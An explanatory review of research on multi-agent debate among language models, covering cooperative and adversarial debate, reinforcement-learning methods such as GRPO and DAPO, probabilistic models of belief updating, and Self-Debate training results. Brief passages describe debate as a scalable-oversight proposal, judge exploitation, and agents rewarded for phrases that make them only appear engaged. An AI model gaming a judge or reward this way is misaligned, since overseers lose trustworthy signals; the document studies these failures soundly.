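# Learned debate and evidence aggregation in multi-agent language-model systems

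## Fixed debate rules and the parts that can be learned

In multi-agent debate, several agents exchange arguments about the same question before the system gives an answer. Each agent is either a separate language model or a role that a shared model plays. The interaction rules determine who speaks, what each agent reads, how it responds and how the system chooses its final answer. In most systems, a person writes these rules beforehand and they stay fixed. In learned debate, training sets some of them instead.

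Researchers use the word "debate" for two arrangements. In cooperative debate, the agents all try to reach the correct answer by showing one another their answers and revising them over several rounds. In adversarial debate, the agents have opposed rewards, and each tries to convince a judge, which may be a person or another model.

### A cooperative debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the cooperative form of debate. They ran copies of a single ChatGPT model, mostly with three agents and two rounds. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In the second, each agent's prompt (the text it reads before writing) contains the other two answers and a request to update its own answer using them as advice. If the agents still disagree, the final answer is the most common one.

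In one of their examples, three agents must find the sum of the positive integers on the faces of a cube. Each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corners add up to 1001. The corner total equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. In the first round the agents chose 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote would have been a three-way tie. After reading one another's reasoning, all three chose 31.

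An agent can also correct only some of its errors when it revises an answer. In a two-agent debate about the number of gems in a chest, the correct total was 595. One agent first answered 225. It then adopted its partner's correct count of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 after another round.

In tests by Du and colleagues, a single agent got 67.0% of 100 arithmetic problems right, a vote among three agents got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the error margins for voting and debate overlapped. The researchers also saw agents converge on a wrong answer and then confidently affirm it. Later comparisons have often found that plain voting does as well as debate.

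### An adversarial debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game as a way for people to train an AI system on questions too hard for them to judge. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on vacation, and a judge decides who wins. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of dispute, not everything about Alaska and Bali, but each agent has a strong incentive to choose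 its best reply at each turn.

The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honest argument is the best strategy, and an agent might learn it through self-play, which means training against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for human judges and real questions.

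They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge only checks one proposed answer, it can settle the problems in the class NP. With optimal play over polynomially many turns, a debate before the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains NP and is thought to be much larger. For example, Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and gives counts for the two halves of the range that add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge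 can test.

The theorem does not limit how much computation the honest side needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework let the honest strategy simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, which no real agent could do. Their protocols reduce this to a polynomial number and also cover stochastic AI systems.

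Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit chosen in advance, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, accuracy rose only to 74.4%. A search procedure with full access to the judge, rather than trained models, chose the players' moves. The result therefore supports the game under near-optimal play but leaves open whether models could learn to play that well through training.

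Cooperative debate is meant to improve the answer, so the agents have to debate every question. Adversarial debate is mainly a source of training reward, and Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can stop at the opening answers. Cooperative debate typically fails when the agents agree on a mistake, while adversarial debate typically fails through judge exploitation, in which agents gain reward from the judge's mistakes instead of from better answers.

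### What a designer fixes

Most designs leave four things to a person's choice, and each of them could come from training.

The first part that can be learned is how agents argue and revise. In Du and colleagues' system, a sentence in the prompt governs this. Prompts that made agents more attached to their own answers produced longer debates and better final answers. Learning this behavior would mean training a model to keep a correct answer when its peers are wrong and to drop a wrong one when they are right. Some systems also divide the work between a generator, which proposes an answer, and a critic, which assesses or corrects it, so each role can be trained separately.

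Debate rules also determine which agents read each other's messages, and when. The pattern of links between agents is called the topology. Du and colleagues linked every agent to every other, but a learned rule could choose the links, the speaking order or when to stop. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tested how much such choices matter. Three fairly small open models forecast the effect of events on US inflation over two rounds of debate. Every protocol used the same 20 events and five random seeds, giving 100 matched runs. In one protocol, agents read what others had already written in the current round. In another, they read only the previous round. A rank-adaptive version added a judge model that tended to let better-rated agents speak earlier and silenced the lowest-rated one in the next round. In the baseline, agents read nothing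 from their peers.

Zargari Marandi measured convergence by how much the spread of the forecasts shrank between rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank-adaptive protocol scored 0.288 higher than plain previous-round reading and 0.322 higher than no interaction, while the two simpler protocols did not reliably beat the baseline. Agents referred to one another most often when they could read the current round. The protocol alone therefore changed how the debates went, but its effect on accuracy is unknown because the study did not measure it. Some of the extra convergence may also come from silencing an agent whose forecast was far from the rest.

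The aggregator combines the agents' answers. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared the accuracy of different decision rules on the same debates. With five agents running Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model on MMLU, a four-option exam test, waiting for unanimity gave the highest accuracy, 61.6%. With seven such agents on a ten-option version, stopping the debate once the answers were concentrated enough gave the highest accuracy, 45.0%. With three agents on MMLU, a judge model that graded the arguments reached 67.2%, though it was much stronger than the debaters. On questions about legal contracts, a single agent running Qwen-2.5 or GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the three-agent debates under all these rules. A learned aggregator would have to learn from data which rule suits each case, or how much weight to give each answer.

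The last part that can be learned is how the debaters respond to the judge, which exists only in adversarial debate. Training updates the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so they learn to produce whatever wins. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the debaters competed. They argued that training the judge at the same time would have assumed that the truth was already known, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

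### Learning from reward

Most of the training in this field is reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next output. The policy samples several outputs for a question, and a scorer gives each one a number, the reward. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer against a known correct one. The trainer then calculates each output's advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

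A popular choice of baseline is the average score of the other attempts at the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in its DeepSeekMath work, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. It saves the trainer from running a second network to estimate the baseline. For answer *i* with reward rᵢ, in a group with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ,

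advantage of answer *i* = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

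Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be unanimous on a collection of 215,608 maths problems. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to σ, so the update is largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong. A variant called DAPO discards the unanimous groups and samples others.

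The division by σ is disputed because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rare correct answer to a hard question then counts for less, although it may be just what the model needs to learn from.

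In a debate, a reward for the final answer reflects many messages by several agents, some helpful and some harmful. Deciding how much each agent or message contributed is the credit assignment problem.

### Changing weights, links or prompts

Training can change different parts of the system. The most thorough option is to change the language model's weights. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) does this with GRPO and DAPO to prepare reasoning models for debate. Changing the weights requires access to them and a lot of computation.

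Training a small controller around frozen language models takes less compute than training the models themselves. The controller can be a set of scores that determine which agents talk. GPTSwarm, a 2024 system, treats the agents as a network and uses reinforcement learning to choose the links.

Feedback can also be text. *OPTAGENT* (Bi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept all models frozen and gave each agent a different profile, such as "logical thinker". Every possible link between two agents starts with a score based on the agents' stated confidence. During training, two linked agents debate a question. Another model, which has the correct answer, comments on whether both got it right and whether their reasoning was coherent. The system then uses this comment to keep or delete the link, which raises or lowers its score. After training, the system builds its network from the highest-scoring links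 and takes a majority vote.

With five GPT-3.5 agents on grade-school maths, simple debate scored 78%, debate with profiles 83% and the full method 87%. The hand-written profiles accounted for more than half of the gain. With three agents, they accounted for all of it. With the stronger GPT-4o, the full method scored 98% and simple debate 97%. Bi and colleagues trained on three questions per dataset and tested on 100, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better.

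OptAgent uses words to change the links between agents, but not their prompts. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the prompts. A model grades each role and each round's summary, and the method then revises the prompts behind the weakest ones. Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model, test and debate framework and fell in the other four. In debates between Llama 3 agents, it rose from 55.1% to 64.6% on medical questions but fell from 53.2% to 52.3% on algebra.

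Rewriting prompts can work better than reinforcement learning. *GEPA* (2025), a method that revises prompts after written reflection on trial runs, outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer runs.

### How common adaptive rules are

Most published debate designs still use fixed rules. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 designs from 141 studies. The links between agents were static in 88.7% of the designs and could change during a debate in 9.9%. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent could read every other agent. Of the 97 designs with a formal rule for reaching a decision, 46.4% used a majority vote.

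However, "dynamic" is a poor proxy for "learned". The dynamic group includes systems that switch agents off by a hand-written rule or let the user choose among them, while a system like OptAgent learns its links in training and then keeps them fixed. A closer measure of learning is the 2.0% of designs that stored the results of debates in a model's weights.

Motger and colleagues finished their literature search in July 2025, and training has become more common since. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey covering work up to May 2026, lists newer methods that assign credit to individual agents, roles and turns. Methods that assign credit to individual messages are still rare.

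## Why untrained debate adds little to a vote

When a cooperative debate ends in a vote, a gain in accuracy can come from the exchange or from the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much each contributes by comparing a majority vote over five agents' first answers with a vote held after two, three or five rounds of debate. Averaged over seven tests, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model scored 72.1% as a single agent, 76.9% with the vote alone and 73.8% with the best of nine debate designs. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% as a single agent, 72.4% with the vote alone and 69.9% with the best debate design.

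Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic. The vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right, while all-to-all debate got 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and two-round debate 73.4%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within two points of each other on each of four tests.

Some of the earlier evidence for debate may also be due to how a script extracted the agents' answers from their text. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% on grade-school maths and voting scored 67.0%. When they instead told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

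### Debate as counting

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model agents that count one another's answers and ignore the arguments. Each agent holds a positive number, or count, for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. If an agent's counts are (2, 3) and the first is for the correct answer, its belief in that answer is 2/5 = 0.4.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets, with its counts for each answer as the parameters. It then draws one answer using those probabilities. Over both draws, the chance of giving the correct answer equals the agent's belief in it. In the next round, the agent reads its neighbours' answers along with its own last answer, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

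Suppose an agent has a total count S and belief p in the correct answer, and reads n neighbours whose average belief is also p. Its expected belief after the update follows in four steps:

1. The agent's count for the correct answer is pS, by the definition of belief.
2. Each neighbour answers correctly with a probability equal to its own belief, so the expected number of correct answers among the n neighbours is np.
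3. The new total is S + n, whatever the neighbours answer.
4. The expected new belief is (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

With counts (2, 3) and four neighbours whose mean belief is 0.4, the agent expects 1.6 correct answers, so its expected belief after the update is (2 + 1.6) / 9, which is again 0.4. This sequence of beliefs is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A single debate can still change the belief, raising it to 6/9 (0.67) if all four neighbours answer correctly or lowering it to 2/9 (0.22) if none do, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

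The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This symmetry condition holds when identical agents all read one another, when each agent reads only itself, and when identical agents form separate groups. It can fail in other topologies, such as three agents in a line. If each has counts (1, 1) and only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is then 0.4, but the average over the agents it reads is 0.383, so its belief should fall slightly in the next round.

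That failure has a limited effect. If all agents start with the same belief, each agent's expected belief stays at that value under any fixed pattern of links, because each update is a weighted average whose weights do not depend on the answers. When agents differ in skill, links can change an agent's expected belief. Even then, if all agents read one another and have equal total counts, their pooled belief is a martingale, so any expected gain by the weaker agents is matched by an equal expected loss among the stronger ones.

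### What the vote does with these beliefs

A vote amplifies whichever answer each agent is most likely to give, right or wrong. If each of five independent agents is right with probability 0.6 and there are only two answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. Choi and colleagues proved that the vote's chance of being right approaches 1 as agents are added, provided that the correct answer is the most likely one. Their bound applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. In the 0.6 case, that means more than 50 agents.

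Debate can make a vote less accurate even when it leaves the agents' average belief unchanged. Suppose five agents start with counts (3, 2) and all read one another. Under the model, a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% without debate. Accuracy falls because the exchange makes the agents' shared belief vary around 0.6, and a rise to 0.8 improves the vote's accuracy by 26 points, while an equal fall to 0.4 reduces it by 37.

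### How well the model fits real agents

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of all-to-all debate. Qwen's accuracy barely changed on medical questions (80.2% in both the first and last rounds) or on a sentence-completion test (79.0% to 78.7%), but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the series starts at 54.0%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% in the main comparison. The first exchange may therefore have caused most of the loss in accuracy before the series begins.

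In a more direct test, they ran the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before it. In six comparisons on formal logic with sparser links, the two differed by at most 2.3 points. So the martingale is a fair approximation in many cases, but real agents sometimes do worse than it predicts.

The model also implies that debate could be improved by making correct answers more likely to survive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried an idealised version in which agents never changed a correct answer. Over five rounds of debate, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. No real system can apply that rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer. Two practical rules used the majority answer instead. Letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority gave 75.2%, and making them adopt the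 majority answer 30% of the time gave 75.8%. Both improved on ordinary debate but fell short of the plain vote's 76.9%.

### What a private critique adds

Agents that only count answers cannot tell a sound argument from a poor one. *Learning from Self-Debate* adds this ability to the model as a "private critique". After reading the debate, an agent adds some extra counts of its own, according to its assessment of the reasoning:

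new counts = old counts + critique + w × neighbours' answers

The weight w determines how much the neighbours' answers matter. Let m be the total size of the critique. Its advantage, δ, is the amount it is expected to put on the correct answer, minus the amount it would put there by merely repeating the agent's current belief:

δ = expected critique on the correct answer − m × p

Under the same symmetry condition as before, the expected count for the correct answer is now pS + wnp + mp + δ, and the total is S + m + wn. Dividing one by the other gives p plus a drift:

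expected change in belief = δ / (S + m + wn)

In the running example, S is 5, the four neighbours have weight 1, and p is 0.4. If the agent adds one unit of critique and puts 0.7 of it on the correct answer, δ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the denominator is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the expected belief rises by 0.03 to 0.43.

If the critique repeats the current belief, δ is zero and the agent's belief is again a martingale. If a wrong argument persuades the agent, δ is negative and debate makes the agent less accurate. The formula shows that improvement requires a positive δ, but it does not explain how a model could come to have one. *Learning from Self-Debate* uses the formula to justify training a model on conflicting answers.

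### Diminishing returns from rounds and agents

Each round adds to the total count, so the same critique moves the belief less the next time. If δ stays at 0.3 in the example, the gains over five rounds are 0.030, 0.020, 0.015, 0.012 and 0.010, and the belief reaches 0.487. Ten rounds bring it to 0.521. In general, if δ is at least μ in every round, and C stands for m + wn, the total gain after T rounds is at least

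(μ / C) × log[(S + (T + 1)C) / (S + C)]

When δ is constant, the true gain also grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount, about 0.04 in this example.

Holding δ constant is optimistic, because it assumes the critique improves as the agent does. If the critique always puts 0.7 on the correct answer, δ shrinks as the belief approaches 0.7. The belief then reaches 0.478 after five rounds, and its expected value can never pass 0.7, however many rounds are added.

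The vote also loses power as agents become more alike. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' choices of an answer, taking the largest value over all answers and pairs. *Learning from Self-Debate* shows that N correlated voters have an effective number of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five voters with correlation ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent voters. Adding agents at the same correlation barely helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The figure comes from an upper bound on the vote's error, so five such voters may not perform exactly like 1.7 independent ones, but it does show why near-copies gain little from voting.

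Debate raises this correlation, because agents read the same messages and revise towards one another. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, observed this in groups of seven agents judging which of two responses was better. At the start, the number of correct agents varied widely from question to question. Two rounds later, the results had clustered at all seven right or all seven wrong. When agents always agree, ρ is 1 and their votes count as one.

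These two effects could explain why debate often works best after a round or two. The first critique changes beliefs the most, and at that point the agents still differ enough for the vote to help.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

An agent could also learn from its peers without checking their arguments if they reported how confident they were. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each neighbour's answer by the neighbour's stated confidence instead of counting every answer as one. The agent's new belief is then a weighted average of its old belief and the share of its neighbours' total confidence that is placed on the correct answer.

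Suppose the four neighbours answer independently, with confidence 0.9 when right and 0.5 when wrong. Starting from counts (2, 3), the expected belief in the correct answer rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. If agents are equally confident when right and wrong, the belief is again a martingale and its expected value stays at 0.40. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected belief rises when identical agents all read one another and confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

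Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train against this in two stages. First, a model learned to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. After the score was rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward was the logarithm of the score for a correct answer and the logarithm of one minus the score for a wrong one, which penalized confident mistakes heavily. Then the model learned to revise after reading other agents' answers and scores, with a reward for correctness added to the confidence reward.

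On a set of hard questions, the training raised the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one from 64% to 76% for Llama and from 58% to 75% for Qwen. During debate training, some agents stopped engaging with their peers and output only a final answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which may encourage agents to appear engaged more than to engage with their peers' arguments.

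On MMLU, a broad exam test, Qwen scored 72.7% with untrained debate, 76.4% with voting and 76.9% with confidence-trained debate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions left out of the training, Qwen scored 33.5% with voting and 35.0% with confidence-trained debate. Llama gained more on GPQA, rising from 29.0% with voting to 35.2% with confidence-trained debate.

A control model, trained to choose the best answer without any confidence reward, helps to separate the effect of that reward from the effect of training in general. When both versions started from deliberately varied answers, Llama scored 35.0% on GPQA with the control training and 35.2% with the confidence reward. Varied answers without any training scored 32.1%, so training to choose among answers added about three points and the confidence reward added almost nothing. The confidence reward made a larger difference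 for Qwen on grade-school maths, where the score was 93.2% with it and 89.3% for the control.

### Starting from different answers

Zhu and colleagues also changed how a debate's starting answers are chosen. They sampled ten candidates and picked five with as many distinct answers as possible. The share of debates with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not have this effect. Qwen often gave the same answer in different words, or in Chinese or Korean.

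They proved that a more varied start improves debate if the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose seven of ten candidates are correct and the other three give different wrong answers. A set of five that includes every distinct answer has only two correct candidates, so the correct share falls from 70% to 40%. Agents that only count answers would then do worse. Variety helps when agents can recognise a correct answer that is in the minority, and that ability again depends on their critique.

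The measurements fit this reading. Without confidence training, starting from varied initial answers helped on several tests but scored lower than a plain vote on the full MMLU (74.3% versus 76.4% for Qwen, and 68.7% versus 71.1% for Llama). In ordinary debates, the variety of initial answers had only a tiny positive correlation with the gain from debate, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

### A theory in which exchange beats voting

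Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues, with a model in which agents weigh what a message contains. Each question has a true "concept", meaning the right way to understand it, along with several wrong ones. An agent reads the messages and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each concept:

new belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × fit with the question × fit with each message

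Here "fit" means how probable the question or message would be if that concept were true. One good argument can therefore outweigh several poor ones. Suppose an agent is choosing between two concepts it finds equally plausible. One message is 20 times more probable under the true concept, and four others are each twice as probable under the false one. The odds become 20 to 16 in favour of the true concept, although four of the five messages support the false one.

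Hu and colleagues assume that the true concept fits the question best and gives the best chance of a correct answer, that agents don't rule out any concept in advance, and that their messages are independent once the concept is fixed. They also assume that at least one opening message, called a "seed", fits the true concept better than any other concept. From these assumptions they derive two theorems, that agents are more likely to answer correctly after reading a set of messages with a seed than one without, and that the final result of a debate beats a vote on the opening answers.

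Neither proof establishes quite that much. The comparison between having a seed and not having one holds only if the other messages are similar, because a weak seed combined with a very misleading message can do more harm than two mildly misleading messages without a seed. The theorem about voting bounds the vote's accuracy by the average agent's accuracy plus an error term. Hu and colleagues treat that term as negligible in large groups, but it includes the whole benefit of voting. When independent agents are each right 60% of the time and there are only two possible answers, voting adds 8 percentage points of accuracy with five agents and about 38 with 101.

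The seed assumption also excludes the cases in which debate does the most harm. In the counting example, an agent's expected belief is 0.426 if at least one of its four neighbours answers correctly and 0.222 if none does. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is still 0.4. Considering only the cases with a correct answer therefore makes belief appear to rise on average, even when it is a martingale.

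The experimental results were mixed. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds in 22 combinations of model and test. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 combinations, lower in six, and the same in one. Most of the differences were within the error margins. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the six tests, scored higher with debate on all of them, with its largest gain from 77.8% to 81.8%. On questions about sport, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 81.8% with voting to 74.0% with debate.

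Even with a strong model, however, debate can do worse than a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 competition maths problems. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4%, while three agents debating for two rounds scored 74.8% and used more than twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). With GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest maths problems, debate scored higher than the vote, 86.4% to 84.7%.

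The two theories differ mainly in whether agents respond to the number of messages or to their content. Yoa and colleagues argue that the theories describe different situations, with debate being neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when at least one has a good answer. But Choi and colleagues' model often contains a good answer too, so the presence of one is not enough to separate the theories.

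### What training has to teach

Each route to improvement makes a different demand on training.

| Source | What makes expected accuracy rise | What agents must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Correct answers survive revision more often than wrong ones | When to keep an answer and when to drop it |
| *Learning from Self-Debate* | The critique favours the correct answer more than current belief does | To judge conflicting reasoning |
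| Zhu and colleagues, on confidence | Correct answers carry more confidence | To report confidence accurately and use that of others |
| Zhu and colleagues, on variety | More distinct starting answers raise the chance of success | To offer different answers and recognise the right one |
| Hu and colleagues | A sound argument gets weight according to its content | To produce such arguments and respond to them |

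These aims can conflict. Agents that learn to recognise the best argument will agree more often, which leaves less for the final vote to correct. Training may also improve the answers they give before any debate. A fair test therefore compares trained debate with a vote among the same trained agents' first answers, since a comparison with the untrained model would also credit debate with any improvement in those first answers.

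## Training one model to revise after reading conflicting answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* introduces Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning to give a model the kind of critique that makes debate useful. A single model writes several answers to a maths problem, reads two of them and answers again. The problems have known solutions, so a verifiable reward can score both the initial answers and the revised one.

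### The training loop

Each training step has five parts:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 256 problems. A checker gives +1 to each answer that matches the known solution and −1 to each that does not.
2. The trainer applies DAPO's filter against unanimous groups, so every remaining problem has at least one right and one wrong answer.
3. The trainer picks 128 of the problems at random and chooses two answers to each. One goes into the prompt as the model's own previous turn, the other as a different solution from another agent.
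4. The prompt tells the model to list the points of conflict, find the faulty steps, defend its answer or switch, and write out a full solution. The model responds eight times to each pair, or four times in the case of the smallest model.
5. The checker scores these second answers in the same way, and the trainer updates the model on both sets.

The first and second answers have separate baselines, so a first answer is rewarded only for being correct, not for prompting a good revision. As training went on, more pairs had second answers that were all correct and so taught the model nothing. As a result, most of the learning from debate happened early.

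### Choosing the two answers

The researchers tried two ways of choosing the pair. Random pairing takes any two of the eight answers, while frequency-based pairing takes one example of each of the two most common final answers.

Suppose the model answers 12 four times, 18 three times and 20 once, and the correct answer is 18. A random pair contains both 12 and 18 only 43% of the time, and contains two identical answers 32% of the time. Frequency-based pairing always pairs 12 with 18. This is more instructive because a recurring wrong answer is plausible to the model, so rejecting it requires closer examination of the reasoning than rejecting a one-off mistake. Random pairs that agree still have some use, since they can teach the model to confirm an answer instead of always changing it.

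Frequency-based pairing can leave out the correct answer when that answer is rare. If 20 were correct in this example, both answers in the pair would be wrong, and the model would have to find a solution that neither contained.

The trainer also shuffles the order of the two answers. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right, so if it always came first, the model could earn reward by choosing the first answer without examining either. The prompt also presents the first answer as the model's own, so a fixed order could teach the model to stick with its own answer regardless of the argument.

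### Results with five agents

The researchers trained three Qwen models and compared each with a version trained only to answer alone, using DAPO. In each evaluation, five copies of a model debated all-to-all for one round and then voted. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three American contests, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives average accuracy over the four problem sets, in percent.

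| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO alone | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| | Random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | +2.2 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO alone | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| | Random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | +1.9 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO alone | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
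| | Random pairs | 56.4 | 60.0 | +3.6 |
| | Frequency-based pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

After debate, the 8B model trained to revise its answers reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for the DAPO model. Better first answers account for 2.5 points of this 8.0-point difference. The other 5.5 come from the exchange, which raised the trained model's accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered the DAPO model's by 0.6.

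The average gives each test equal weight, although an AIME contest has only 30 problems. Debate raised the accuracy of the 8B model's vote by just 0.2 points on MATH500. The gains were larger on the contests, from 80.0% to 88.0% on AMC, from 33.3% to 37.9% on AIME 2024 and from 25.6% to 32.2% on AIME 2025.

Extra computation does not explain the improvement in revision from self-debate training. Self-debate uses more computation per step than DAPO, so the researchers stopped the 4B model's self-debate training after 125 steps, when it had used less computation than the full 200-step DAPO run. Voting over the model's first answers scored 51.8%, a point lower than for the DAPO model, but after debate it scored 55.8% and the DAPO model scored 52.9%.

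Counts of individual revisions also support the claim that the 4B model learned to revise. After one round, 9.4% of agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with 5.3% for the DAPO model, and 2.2% moved from right to wrong, compared with 3.3%. The written critiques improved less. A judge model gave them 3.7 points out of 9, up from 3.2, and only 0.9 out of 3 for correctness. The agents apparently improved more at choosing an answer than at explaining what was wrong with the others.

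The improvement carried over to two other topologies, tested on the 3B and 4B models. In the sparse version, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. Debate raised the trained 3B model's vote by 1.7 points and the 4B model's by 5.2, while the DAPO versions changed by −1.8 and +2.6. In the centralised version, one agent reads all the answers and writes an updated one. The trained models gained 4.6 and 5.5 points, against 1.2 and 2.9 for DAPO. However, the centralised runs started from weaker votes, and the 4B model finished at 54.9%, barely above the 54.2% it reached by voting without debate in the main comparison.

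Outside maths, frequency-based training kept debate from lowering the average score but did little to make debate raise it. On four tests of common sense, medical knowledge and human preferences, debate lowered the DAPO model's average from 71.9% to 70.7%. With frequency-based training, the average was 73.6% before debate and 73.8% after it.

### Where debate still hurts

On MATH500, debate lowered the accuracy of the trained 4B model's vote from 87.0% to 85.9%, a smaller loss than the DAPO model's 3.8 points. The vote got worse even though the individual agents improved, with 6.1% moving from wrong to right and 4.9% from right to wrong. The exchange probably weakened the vote by making the agents more alike. When a different prompt asked the agents to reflect on their answers, the loss was much larger, from 79.6% to 72.2%.

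In one MATH500 problem, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. One agent added its own question about the coefficient of k and answered 2. As the debate continued, more agents adopted the wrong answer and wrote longer solutions to support it.

The researchers suggest that long, wrong solutions dominate what the agents read. Wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens, while right ones averaged 2,227. But harder problems probably produce both longer solutions and more errors, so these averages do not show that length itself persuades the agents. Cutting all solutions to the same length before the exchange would be a better test.

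### A larger vote from the same model

The trained 8B model did even better with a larger vote and no debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* reports an average of 65.0% for the vote and 61.6% for debate, but the two methods used different numbers of samples. A debate among five agents produces ten answers per problem, five before the exchange and five after it. The larger vote used 32 answers per problem on the three contests and only four on MATH500.

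| Test | Debate, 10 answers | Vote | Answers in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 4 |
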